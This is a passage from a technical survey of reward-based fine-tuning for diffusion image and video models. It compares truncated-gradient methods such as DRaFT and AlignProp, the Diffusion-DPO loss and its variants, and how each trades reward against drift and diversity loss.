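Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian of step $t$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the step's output with respect to its input. Steps are numbered in descending order, so $i = 1$ is the last step, and its term contains no Jacobians. The term for $i = 50$, the first step of a 50-step chain, contains 49 because a change made there passes through 49 more steps before it reaches the image.

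A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant during backpropagation. Placing one on $x_K$ doesn't change the generated image, but it ends the sum at $i = K$. In *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that the truncated gradient differs from the full gradient, on average, by exactly the missing terms, and warn that it may no longer point in a direction that increases the reward. Suppose a change to the weights raises the reward by 1 through the last step but lowers it by 0.03 through each of the 49 earlier steps. Its total effect is $1 - 49 \times 0.03 = -0.47$, but with $K = 1$ the truncated gradient is $+1$, so training makes the change even though it lowers the reward.

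Truncation can also remove the terms that make the gradient explode. If every Jacobian stretched the gradient by a factor of 1.1, the gradient would grow about 117 times between the image and the starting noise, 50 steps back. Over 10 steps it would grow only 2.6 times. With a factor of 0.9, it would shrink over 50 steps to about half a percent of its size. When Clark and colleagues measured the gradient at different truncation lengths $K$, its norm exploded as $K$ grew.

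They also measured the angle between the gradient for $K = 1$ and the gradients for larger $K$, and found the two almost perpendicular beyond $K = 30$. Even at that angle, following the last step's gradient can still raise the reward. Suppose the 50 terms have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another. Their sum then makes an angle of 82° with the last step's term, because there are 49 others. If each term is 1.1 times as long as the one after it in the sampling order, the angle is 89.8°. In both cases, a small move along the last step's term raises the reward because nothing in the other terms opposes it. Truncation does harm when the missing terms point the other way, as in the example with $-0.47$, but we can't tell from the angle alone whether that is happening.

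### One algorithm with different stopping points

Clark and colleagues present their own methods and ReFL as variants of a single algorithm that differ in where they place the stop-gradient and which image the reward model scores. AlignProp fits the same scheme.

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All | The finished image |
| DRaFT-$K$ | The last $K$ | The finished image |
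| DRaFT-LV | The last one, with extra noise samples | The finished image and re-noised versions of it |
| ReFL | One, at a random point near the end | The one-step guess $\hat{x}_0$ from that point |
| AlignProp | The last $K$, with $K$ random | The finished image |

DRaFT-LV (short for "low variance") uses less computation to get a reliable gradient at $K = 1$. DRaFT-1 calls the denoiser 50 times to generate an image but gets only one last-step gradient from it. DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it in one step, scores the result, and repeats this $n$ times. Clark and colleagues used $n = 2$, which added about 10% to the computation and made training roughly twice as fast.

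Clark and colleagues' version of ReFL picks its random step from the last 20 of 50 denoising steps. If the range contains only the last step, ReFL is the same as DRaFT-1. At earlier steps, the gradient still passes through only one call to the denoiser, but the reward model scores a blurrier image than the one users will see.

AlignProp comes from Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They wanted gradients from the whole chain, but backpropagating through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 1 terabyte of memory. Training only a LoRA adapter halved that, and recomputing intermediate results, as in DRaFT, reduced it to 15 gigabytes. However, the model then collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image whatever the prompt. Backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps, with $K$ fixed, would have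 avoided the long chain but ignored the early steps, so they drew $K$ uniformly from 0 to 50 for each update.

Random truncation lets every step contribute sometimes, but it doesn't remove the bias. Step $i$ receives a gradient only when $K \ge i$, which happens with probability $(51 - i)/51$. On average, the last step gets 98% of its proper weight, the middle of the chain about half, and the first step 2%. Tallec and Ollivier's 2017 paper *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, which Prabhudesai and colleagues build on, corrects this bias with compensation factors. The AlignProp gradient omits these factors, which would multiply the first step's rare contribution by 51, on top of any growth it had already undergone.

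The taper may be what makes the method usable. With a growth factor of 1.1 per step, full backpropagation would multiply the first step's term by 107. Averaging over random $K$ reduces the largest multiplier to about 9, at around the tenth step from the start. AlignProp's gradient therefore still comes mostly from fairly early steps, but the weighting is much less uneven than under full backpropagation.

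### Conflicting results on the best $K$

In 2023, Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps at each of five truncation lengths. The base model scores 0.2695.

| $K$ | HPSv2 score | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
| 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |

Full backpropagation achieved less than half the gain of the best setting, even though each of its updates took more compute. The scores for $K$ = 1, 5 and 10 differ only slightly, and each setting has only one score, so these results don't establish that 5 is the optimum. ReFL reached 0.3427 and DRaFT-LV 0.3536. In a separate ablation with the LAION aesthetic predictor, the results also got worse as $K$ rose above 10.

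Exploding gradients explain part of this. Clark and colleagues clipped gradients in all their runs, scaling down any gradient whose norm exceeded a limit. In a test on PickScore, they varied the limit from 0.001 to 1,000. The tightest limit helped a great deal and the loosest hindered training when $K = 50$, but the limit made almost no difference when $K = 1$.

Occasional huge gradients would cause such a pattern, but gradients that were always 100 times too large would not, because Adam would cancel the difference. If one gradient is 117 times the usual size, then with Clark and colleagues' settings, Adam's running average of gradient size rises so much that ordinary updates shrink to about a quarter of their normal size. A thousand updates later, they are still at about 40%. Tight clipping prevents this by keeping any single batch from dominating. But it can't restore a sensible balance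 between early and late steps within one gradient, and it did not fully close the gap between $K = 50$ and $K = 1$.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found nearly the reverse order. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same reward for 100 epochs. On Clark and colleagues' scale, their score on the training prompts rose from 0.274 for the base model to 0.291 with $K = 1$, 0.314 with $K = 10$ and 0.330 with random $K$. Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, and their reward curves fell sharply, with a worse collapse the fewer steps the gradient covered.

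In the newest of these results, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. It uses a frozen vision-language model in place of a trained reward model. The vision-language model answers questions about the video, such as whether the motion is plausible. On VBench-2.0, a benchmark for generated video, the fine-tuned model reportedly scored 53.16 with $K = 1$, barely above the base model's 52.99, and 55.38 with $K = 4$.

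| Work | Training reward | Learning rate | Effect of a larger $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | HPSv2 | 0.0002, decaying | Little change up to 10, then much lower reward |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | HPSv2 | 0.001 | Higher reward from 1 to 10, highest with random $K$ |
| Ren and colleagues | LAION aesthetic | 0.0005 | Less severe collapse |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | Answers of a vision-language model | 0.00001 | Higher benchmark score from 1 to 4 |

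The video result conflicts less than it seems to with Clark and colleagues' result. *Diffusion-DRF* trains with 25 sampling steps, so $K = 4$ covers 16% of the chain, as $K = 8$ would with 50 steps. That lies between two settings that did well in Clark and colleagues' table. VBench-2.0 was also not the training reward, so a setting can score better on it without raising the training reward faster. *Diffusion-DRF* justifies truncation by saying that it speeds up training and improves performance compared with backpropagating through the whole chain.

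The disagreement over HPSv2 is harder to explain. With $K = 1$, Prabhudesai and colleagues' AlignProp run gained only 0.017, while Clark and colleagues' run gained 0.077 on the same reward from a similar base model. The gap may come from AlignProp's learning rate, which was five times Clark and colleagues' starting value, or from the different prompts and numbers of updates in the two papers. A learning rate that works for random $K$ may work poorly for $K = 1$, and neither paper reports tuning it separately for each $K$. Even AlignProp's best score is below what Clark and colleagues got with $K = 1$, so the AlignProp ablation is weak evidence that short truncation underfits in general.

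The learning rate could also explain why full backpropagation collapsed within two epochs in one paper but only learned slowly in the other. Prabhudesai and colleagues don't list clipping among their settings. If the learning rate is high and the early steps, which decide the composition, dominate the gradients, the weights could move quickly towards one composition for every prompt. Nobody has tested this by changing one setting at a time.

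Ren and colleagues' result fits worst. They used the same base model and reward as one of Clark and colleagues' ablations, and a similar learning rate (0.0005 compared with 0.0004). The lack of clipping is an unlikely cause, because clipping mattered little at $K = 1$. They use "collapse" to mean that the output degenerates into pure noise, whereas Clark and colleagues' runs on the aesthetic reward ended in near-identical but attractive images that still scored highly. In another experiment in Ren and colleagues' paper, a version of their method that amounts to $K = 1$ scored higher than the base model on all four reward models, with the aesthetic score rising from 4.42 to 5.78. So truncation to one step does not always produce noise, even in their code. A fault specific to the longer or less stable runs seems a more likely cause than a general effect of truncation.

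### Whether a small $K$ reduces drift

All these ablations compare values of $K$ by their score after a fixed amount of training. They don't show whether a smaller $K$ gives less drift at the same reward, which a developer needs to know to use $K$ in place of a KL penalty.

In Clark and colleagues' experiments, lowering $K$ from 50 to 1 more than doubled the gain in training reward over the same number of steps. Faster optimization means reaching sooner the region where the reward model's errors matter, so at a fixed step count the truncated model has probably drifted further. A fair test would save checkpoints from both runs and compare the $K = 1$ model, at the checkpoint where it first reached 0.3033, with the finished $K = 50$ model on KL divergence, diversity and held-out reward. Clark and colleagues did plot a held-out reward against the training reward to compare other regularizers,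 but they used DRaFT-LV throughout and did not vary $K$.

In a simple enough model, $K$ has no effect on the trade-off between reward and drift. Let a sampler start from a standard normal $x_T$ and add the same trainable number $\theta$ at each of 50 steps, so that $x_0 = x_T + 50\theta$, and let the reward be $r(x_0) = x_0$. The full gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 50, and the truncated gradient is $K$. Both are positive, so both runs pass through the same series of models, which are normal distributions with a rising mean and a variance of 1. Plain gradient ascent moves more slowly when $K$ is small, but Adam moves at the same speed because it cancels the difference in gradient size. All of these models lie on the reward–drift frontier.

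In real networks, which have many weights, $K$ also changes the direction of training, so a small $K$ could help or hurt. It could help because gradients from long chains are erratic, and erratic updates make the weights drift without raising the reward. The argument that it hurts is at least as strong. The truncated gradient ignores an update's effect through the early steps, so nothing discourages changes there that alter the composition for no benefit.

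The evidence only rules out a strong regularizing effect from truncation. Jena and colleagues' severely collapsed models, described at the start, were trained with the gradient cut to a single step. Clark and colleagues' models trained with $K = 1$ also lost diversity and photorealism. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare sample images after equal numbers of updates and report that ReFL, whose gradient also covers one step, had over-optimized by update 14. They don't give the rewards at that point, so we can't tell from the images whether ReFL had drifted more relative to its reward gain.

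*Diffusion-DRF* is a better-controlled warning because it applies the same truncation to different rewards, so the difference in results comes from the reward. When the training signal was VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences, the benchmark score peaked at step 500 and then declined, and the best checkpoint scored 52.4 for diversity, down from the base model's 58.6. With the vision-language model's detailed answers as the signal, the benchmark score peaked at step 1,500 and diversity rose to 64.4, but those runs still collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

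Clark and colleagues' results also give a small hint that the extra reward gained from a more efficient gradient may not carry over to other rewards. When they trained on HPSv2, DRaFT-LV beat DRaFT-1 by 0.0069 on that reward. When they trained on PickScore and held out HPSv2, DRaFT-LV scored 0.2870 on HPSv2 and DRaFT-1 scored 0.2875. If DRaFT-LV, the faster method, also gained more on PickScore, none of that extra gain carried over to HPSv2. But the comparison doesn't include the PickScore values, and both methods use $K = 1$, so it concerns speed, not truncation length.

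### Why early steps change anyway

Every step uses the same network, so an update computed at the last step also changes the weights used at the first step for the next image. The network receives the step number as an input, so it could learn to behave differently only at the end, but nothing in the gradient restricts the change to those steps. A network that has learned to make nearly finished images more colourful will probably treat noisier ones similarly.

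A small change to a sampler can have a large effect when it is repeated at every sampling step. Take a sampler that multiplies its input by $s$ at each step, with $s = 1$ at first, so that a standard normal $x_T$ comes out unchanged. Suppose a reward favours values near zero and training lowers $s$ to 0.95. Using the new value only at the last step would leave the outputs with 95% of their original spread, but using it at all 50 steps leaves $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. A gradient backpropagated through just one sampling step would be enough to cause this collapse.

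This would explain why, in Clark and colleagues' switching test, the adapter had to be on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially. If training with a truncated gradient had changed only the end of the chain, turning the adapter on for just the last 2 or 5 steps would have reproduced nearly the whole effect.

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a finer version of this test on an adapter trained with their own method, switching it off for ten steps at a time. Switching it off during early steps mainly changed the content of the image, while switching it off during late steps changed fine detail. They had trained it with random $K$, so it had received some direct signal from early steps. Both tests rely on looking at sample images, and neither measures how much each part of the chain contributes to the total drift.

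A developer who wants to confine the change to late steps therefore cannot rely on $K$, and has to turn the adapter off during the early sampling steps, as in Jena and colleagues' annealed guidance. *ImageReFL* (2025) proposes a similar hard switch, using the reward-tuned model only in the later part of sampling so that the base model can determine the overall structure. It combines this with a training method that starts from real images and keeps a standard diffusion loss alongside the reward.

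### Giving the early steps their own signal

Other researchers see the missing gradient as the problem and try to supply it without the long product of Jacobians. One can see how this is possible by rearranging the DDIM update. Divide both sides by $\alpha_{t-1}$ and write $\rho_t = \sigma_t/\alpha_t$ for the ratio of noise to signal:

$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}} = \frac{x_t}{\alpha_t} - (\rho_t - \rho_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

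Adding up all the steps, with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\rho_0 = 0$, gives the finished image as the rescaled starting noise minus a weighted sum of every noise prediction:

$$x_0 = \frac{x_T}{\alpha_T} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - \rho_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

Each prediction therefore has a direct route to the image, and an indirect one through its effect on later predictions. The Jacobians of the denoiser belong to the indirect route. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes it by placing a stop-gradient on the denoiser's input at every step, which leaves

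$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - \rho_{t-1})\, \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\, \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

No term contains a product that could explode, and every step can contribute. The early steps receive most of the weight. Between $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the ratio $\rho_t$ falls from 9.95 to 0.48, so the steps in that range have a combined weight of about 9.5, compared with 0.5 for all later steps. This gradient is also biased, because it ignores the effect of earlier predictions on later ones, whereas DRaFT-$K$ ignores whole steps.

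*EasyTune*, a method for generating human motion, also cuts the dependence between denoising steps. It updates the model at each step rather than at the end of the chain, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. But the reward must then be computed on unfinished motions, much as ReFL computes it on unfinished images.

Ren and colleagues replace the missing derivatives with estimates. Their method computes an exact gradient for the last step. It also backpropagates within a random stretch of 2 steps elsewhere, and uses the reward to judge whether a random disturbance at the end of the stretch helped. For the remaining steps, it adds small random noise to the weights and favours the noise that came with higher rewards. They prove that the combined estimate is unbiased, though estimates based on random disturbances vary more than exact gradients.

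On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method raised HPSv2 from 22.08 to 29.22 on their scale, compared with 27.02 for AlignProp. With only the last step's gradient and without the two estimated parts, it reached 23.66, so the signal from the early steps clearly raised the reward. As with the ablations over $K$, these scores don't show how far each model had drifted.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training only on late steps encourages reward hacking. This is plausible because the objects are already in place near the end of sampling, so the easiest way to raise the score is to change colour and texture. If the reward model overrates a certain tint, late-step training has few ways to raise the score other than adding that tint.

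The paper's method, SRPO, adds known noise to an image, has the model remove a small part of it, and removes the rest using the known values. The result is clear enough to score even when the starting point was very noisy, so the gradient can reach early steps through a single call to the denoiser. SRPO also changes the reward by comparing an image's score under a prompt with desirable words added to its score under one with undesirable words added, so a bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. Because that comparison targets hacking directly, an improvement by the full method is not by itself evidence that late-step training caused the hacking. Clark and colleagues' switching tests also complicate that explanation, since their last-step gradient changed the early steps too.

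Methods that don't use a reward gradient can also choose which denoising steps to train. P-GRAFT, from *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), uses the finished image's reward to train the model's distribution at an intermediate noise level, so the learning happens in the early denoising steps.

SRPO and P-GRAFT therefore train the early steps, which *ImageReFL* and annealed guidance leave to the base model. Using the base model for these steps protects diversity, while training them with a reward signal can correct the number or position of objects and may make the optimizer less dependent on colour and texture. Developers who train the early steps need some other protection against diversity collapse, and those who leave them to the base model still have to watch for reward exploits in colour and texture.

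## The reference term inside Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO trains a model on pairs of images made for the same prompt, where a person has picked the better one. It needs no separate reward model. The base model serves as a frozen reference, and the loss depends on how much the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the reference model's on the same images. Although this loss is derived from the KL-penalized objective, it limits drift only weakly, because it compares the two images in a pair and doesn't limit how far the predictions for both can move together.

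### From the tilted optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) for language models in 2023. They rearranged the formula for the tilted optimum $p^*$ to give the reward, as Centered Reward Distillation later did. The reward equals $\beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, $\beta \log Z_c$. Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, written $\lambda$ in the formulas above. DPO therefore treats $\hat r_\theta = \beta \log (p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward, as the reward of the model in training.

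The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to people's choices. If $x^w$ is the preferred image and $x^l$ the rejected one, the probability of that choice is

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w, c) - r(x^l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. The term with $Z_c$ is the same for both images, so it cancels. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible:

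$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x^w, c) - \hat r_\theta(x^l, c)\big)\Big]$$

### From likelihoods to denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues adapted this loss to diffusion models in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). As with DPOK, the probability of a finished image has no usable formula, so their derivation uses several approximations. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the derivation.

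Diffusion-DPO first replaces the probability of an image with the probability of a denoising chain, averaged over the chains that could have led to that image. This average sits inside $\log \sigma$. Because $-\log \sigma$ is convex, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the original loss, by Jensen's inequality. Training can estimate this bound from one random noise level at a time.

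There is still no practical way to sample the chains by which the model would have reached a given image, so Wallace and colleagues add noise to the image instead, as in pretraining. This substitution is accurate only as far as the model's denoising chains resemble the noising process, and with it the loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Each step's log-ratio then reduces to a difference between two denoising errors, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. In practice, researchers treat this weight as a constant, $\omega$.

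Write $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$ for the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the added noise $\epsilon$, and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\bar\beta\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \bar\beta = \beta T \omega$$

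where $T$ is the number of noise levels in training, usually 1,000. It falls when the fine-tuned model improves on the reference model by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

Papers often write $\beta$ for $\bar\beta$, and the values look very large. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,500 and attributes it to Wallace and colleagues, while *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) use 5,000. Part of the difference may be notation, since *ColorFLUX* (2026) writes the loss with $\beta/2$, so a value of 5,000 there would equal 2,500 in the formula above.

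The constant weight also affects the sampling steps at which the model learns most. Kang and colleagues measured the implicit reward on 500 image pairs in each of ten ranges of noise levels and found that it was smaller at the noisy early steps. Diffusion-DPO therefore has a weaker signal at the steps that determine the image's composition.

### One pair in numbers

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, write out the gradient for a pair:

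$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \bar\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\big(e^w_\theta - e^l_\theta\big), \qquad u = -\bar\beta\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The number $u$ is the preferred image's relative advantage. A descent step lowers the preferred image's error and raises the rejected one's, with a strength that depends on $\sigma(-u)$. Suppose that $\bar\beta = 2{,}500$ and that the reference model's errors are 0.1200 on the preferred image and 0.1300 on the rejected one. These numbers are invented:

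| State of the model | Preferred error | Rejected error | $u$ | Loss | $\sigma(-u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1200 | 0.1300 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Small gain | 0.1196 | 0.1304 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Larger gain | 0.1190 | 0.1310 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Both worse | 0.1230 | 0.1360 | 7.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Both much worse, equally | 0.1700 | 0.1800 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

By the third row, the gradient has fallen to about one seventy-fifth of its initial strength, although each error has changed by less than 1%, so training on this pair has almost stopped. At $\bar\beta = 250$, the same errors would give $u = 0.5$ and a factor of 0.378, so training would keep pushing the two images apart. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits drift by making the gradient shrink sooner.

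In the fourth row, the model has become worse at denoising both images, yet the loss is the lowest in the table. In the last row, it has become much worse at both by the same amount, and the loss is the same as at the start.

### Why this is weaker than a penalty on drift

A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base model, and the pull grows with distance. The DPO gradient on a pair weakens as $u$ grows, but it reverses only when preferences conflict. If 80% of people prefer the first image, the average loss is lowest at $u = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$ and rises beyond that. Conflicting choices on very similar pairs have the same effect.

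When choices are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, whatever $\beta$ is. If people always agreed on a complete ranking of the images for a prompt, the loss would approach its minimum only as all the probability moved to the top image, which is the same collapse as in Jena and colleagues' lemma. The loss does not guarantee that a model avoids mode collapse, although *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes Diffusion-DPO as a way to align models without it.

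The loss also says little about images outside the dataset. Suppose a base model produces four images, A to D, with a probability of 25% each, and the dataset contains only the pair A and B. These two models both make A three times as likely as B:

| Model | A | B | C | D | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild change | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 0.07 nats |
| Severe change | 3% | 1% | 96% | 0% | 1.20 nats |

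The two models have the same DPO loss because the loss depends only on the odds between A and B relative to the base model's odds. A KL penalty would be 18 times larger for the second model. If the dataset's pairs connected all four images, their relative odds would determine the whole distribution. But any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the images a diffusion model can produce.

In the second model, A and B have both become much rarer and an image that nobody rated has taken their place. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes this for language models. If an average update lowers the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, the lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset. The unrated images that gain probability won't be random, because a trained network generalizes from the images it has seen. But Diffusion-DPO's loss isn't computed on those images,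 whereas DPOK's penalty compares the models on fresh samples, which can include them. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Diffusion-DPO trains on external images distributed differently from the model's own output.

### When preferred images become less likely

The probability of the preferred response can fall during DPO training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces it to spillover between similar responses. In its language-model experiments, one update on a single pair also raised the probability of responses that resembled the preferred one. Spillover can also happen in Diffusion-DPO, because both images in a pair illustrate the same prompt, and a change that makes the rejected image harder to denoise will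 often do the same to the preferred one.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, derive when this happens. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the two images' errors. One small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred image's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g^w\|^2 - g^w \cdot g^l\big)$$

so the error rises whenever $g^w \cdot g^l$ exceeds $\|g^w\|^2$. Suppose $g^w$ has length 1, $g^l$ has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their product is 1.2, so the preferred error rises by $0.2\eta$. The rejected error rises by $1.05\eta$, and the loss counts the step as an improvement.

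The imbalance tends to grow because the preferred error cannot go below zero, the rejected error has no upper limit, and the gradient of a squared error increases with the error. *Rethinking DPO* finds a similar asymmetry in language models, where the logarithm magnifies the effect of the rejected response as it becomes less likely.

Fu and colleagues observed the result on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they trained it for 2,000 steps on Pick-a-Pic v2, the dataset behind PickScore, with 2,048 pairs per step. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors rose relative to the reference model's. Sample images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. In a longer run, HPSv2 and PickScore rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Denoising error is an indirect measure of probability, but the held-out scores and the images are consistent with the rise in error.

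Displacement can also lower the preferred answer's probability without taking it below its level under the reference model. *ACPO* (2026) tracks implicit rewards in models that take images as input and answer in text. Under DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means that the preferred answer was still more probable than under the reference model. In Fu and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the preferred images ended up worse than under the reference model.

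Their remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, shrinks the rejected image's gradient by the factor

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1 - \mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

which they keep between 0 and 1. When the two gradients don't conflict, it is 1. To save computation, they use gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its weights, and the margin $\mu$ makes up for the difference. The guarantee that the preferred error won't rise holds only for small steps, but in their runs it fell early and stayed low. These are their scores on the HPSv2 test prompts:

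| Training | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPSv2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2697 | −0.05 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.17 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2827 | 0.62 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |
| Supervised, preferred images only | 0.2838 | 0.66 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard helps a lot, but supervised training that ignores the rejected images does slightly better on both scores. With $\mu = 0.9$, the value used for that model, the rejected image has about a tenth of its usual influence when the two gradients are similar. The safeguarded method is then close to supervised training, which may explain much of its gain. On SDXL, supervised training makes the model worse, probably because SDXL already produces better images than many of those in the dataset. The comparison with rejected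 images is useful there, and the safeguard adds little.

Fu and colleagues evaluated official checkpoints wherever these existed, so the plain and safeguarded Diffusion-DPO models may differ in more than the safeguard, which makes their scores harder to compare.

*Reg-DPO* (2025) protects the preferred sample in video generation more directly, by adding a supervised loss to DPO's.

### When the reference model is the problem

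Hong and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that the reference model holds training back when its images differ in style from the preferred ones. They call this reference mismatch. A lower loss means that the preferred image's log-probability has gained on the rejected image's, compared with the gap under the reference model:

$$\log p_\theta(x^w) - \log p_\theta(x^l) > \log p_{\text{ref}}(x^w) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)$$

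If the reference model makes a preferred cartoon 1,000 times less likely than a rejected photograph, the fine-tuned model can satisfy this inequality and still rarely generate cartoons. For example, if fine-tuning improves the cartoon's odds relative to the photograph by a factor of 20, the cartoon is still 50 times less likely.

Hong and colleagues also argue that in the reverse case, where the reference model already strongly favours the preferred image, the model has little left to learn. This argument is less convincing because the loss measures change from the reference model, so $u$ starts at 0 and the gradient starts at half strength however large the original gap.

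Their method, margin-aware preference optimization (MaPO), drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[e^w_\theta - b\,\log \sigma\Big(T\big[\phi(e^w_\theta) - \phi(e^l_\theta)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(e) = \frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}$$

where $b$ is a weight, 0.05 by default. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred image, which works against likelihood displacement. The second widens the gap between the images. The score $\phi$ falls from 1 at an error of 0 to 0.58 at an error of 1 and 0.03 at an error of 5, so making a rejected image ever worse brings less and less benefit.

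In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested MaPO on SDXL with 1,000 pairs in which the preferred image was a cartoon or pixel art and the rejected one was realistic. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o chose MaPO's images over those from both Diffusion-DPO and supervised training in more than 73% of cases for cartoons and almost every case for pixel art. On a dataset whose rejected images were sexual, it rated MaPO safer than Diffusion-DPO 87% of the time.

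These results show that MaPO changes style more readily, but they don't establish that the reference model was the obstacle. Supervised training has no reference model either, and it also did worse than MaPO. Hong and colleagues also lowered Diffusion-DPO's $\beta$ from 2,500 to 1,000, 500 and 50 on the cartoon data. If the reference were the main obstacle, this fifty-fold reduction should have helped considerably, but lines and details became only slightly more cartoon-like, and a prompt full of photography terms still produced no cartoon. They say the small dataset may be partly responsible. MaPO also combines a supervised term with a contrast against rejected images, which could explain its advantage just as well as the missing reference does.

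With ordinary preference data, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO perform about equally on SDXL. In Fu and colleagues' later evaluation, MaPO scored higher on HPSv2 (0.2934 to 0.2927) and Diffusion-DPO scored higher on ImageReward (1.02 to 0.97). In Hong and colleagues' runs, MaPO took 14.5% less time to train because it doesn't evaluate a second model.

Jena and colleagues extend the objection to the explicit KL penalty and to LoRA scaling, since both pull the fine-tuned model towards the base model. A developer who wants a large change in style has reason to weaken any of these controls, but doing so also removes some protection against unwanted changes.

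When Kang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model every 32 iterations, training destroyed the model's ability to produce plausible images. This suggests that a fixed reference provides some protection, even though the loss doesn't penalize drift directly. As a compromise, they let the reference move but froze it once it had drifted a set distance from the pretrained model. Together with more weight on the early sampling steps, this raised the average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 across five automatic scores from 69% to 79%. They measured the distance by the change in average denoising error on preferred images, which can miss drift if the model improves on some images and gets worse on others.

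*Towards General Preference Alignment* combines a fixed reference with the model from the previous training round, and got its best results with an intermediate weight on the fixed reference.

### How β, learning rate and step count set the drift

How far a run drifts depends on $\beta$, which determines how soon the gradient on a pair fades, and on the learning rate and number of steps, which limit how far the weights can move. A change that affects both images equally leaves $u$ unchanged, so $\beta$ does not limit it, and only a low learning rate or a short run can keep it small.

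Fu and colleagues' runs on FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion parameters, show how much the learning rate matters. They kept $\beta$ at 1,000 and the reference model fixed throughout:

| Run | Learning rate | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.2889 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.00001 | 0.2467 | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.0000001 | 0.2881 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
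| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.00001 | 0.2991 | 1.11 | 0.71 |

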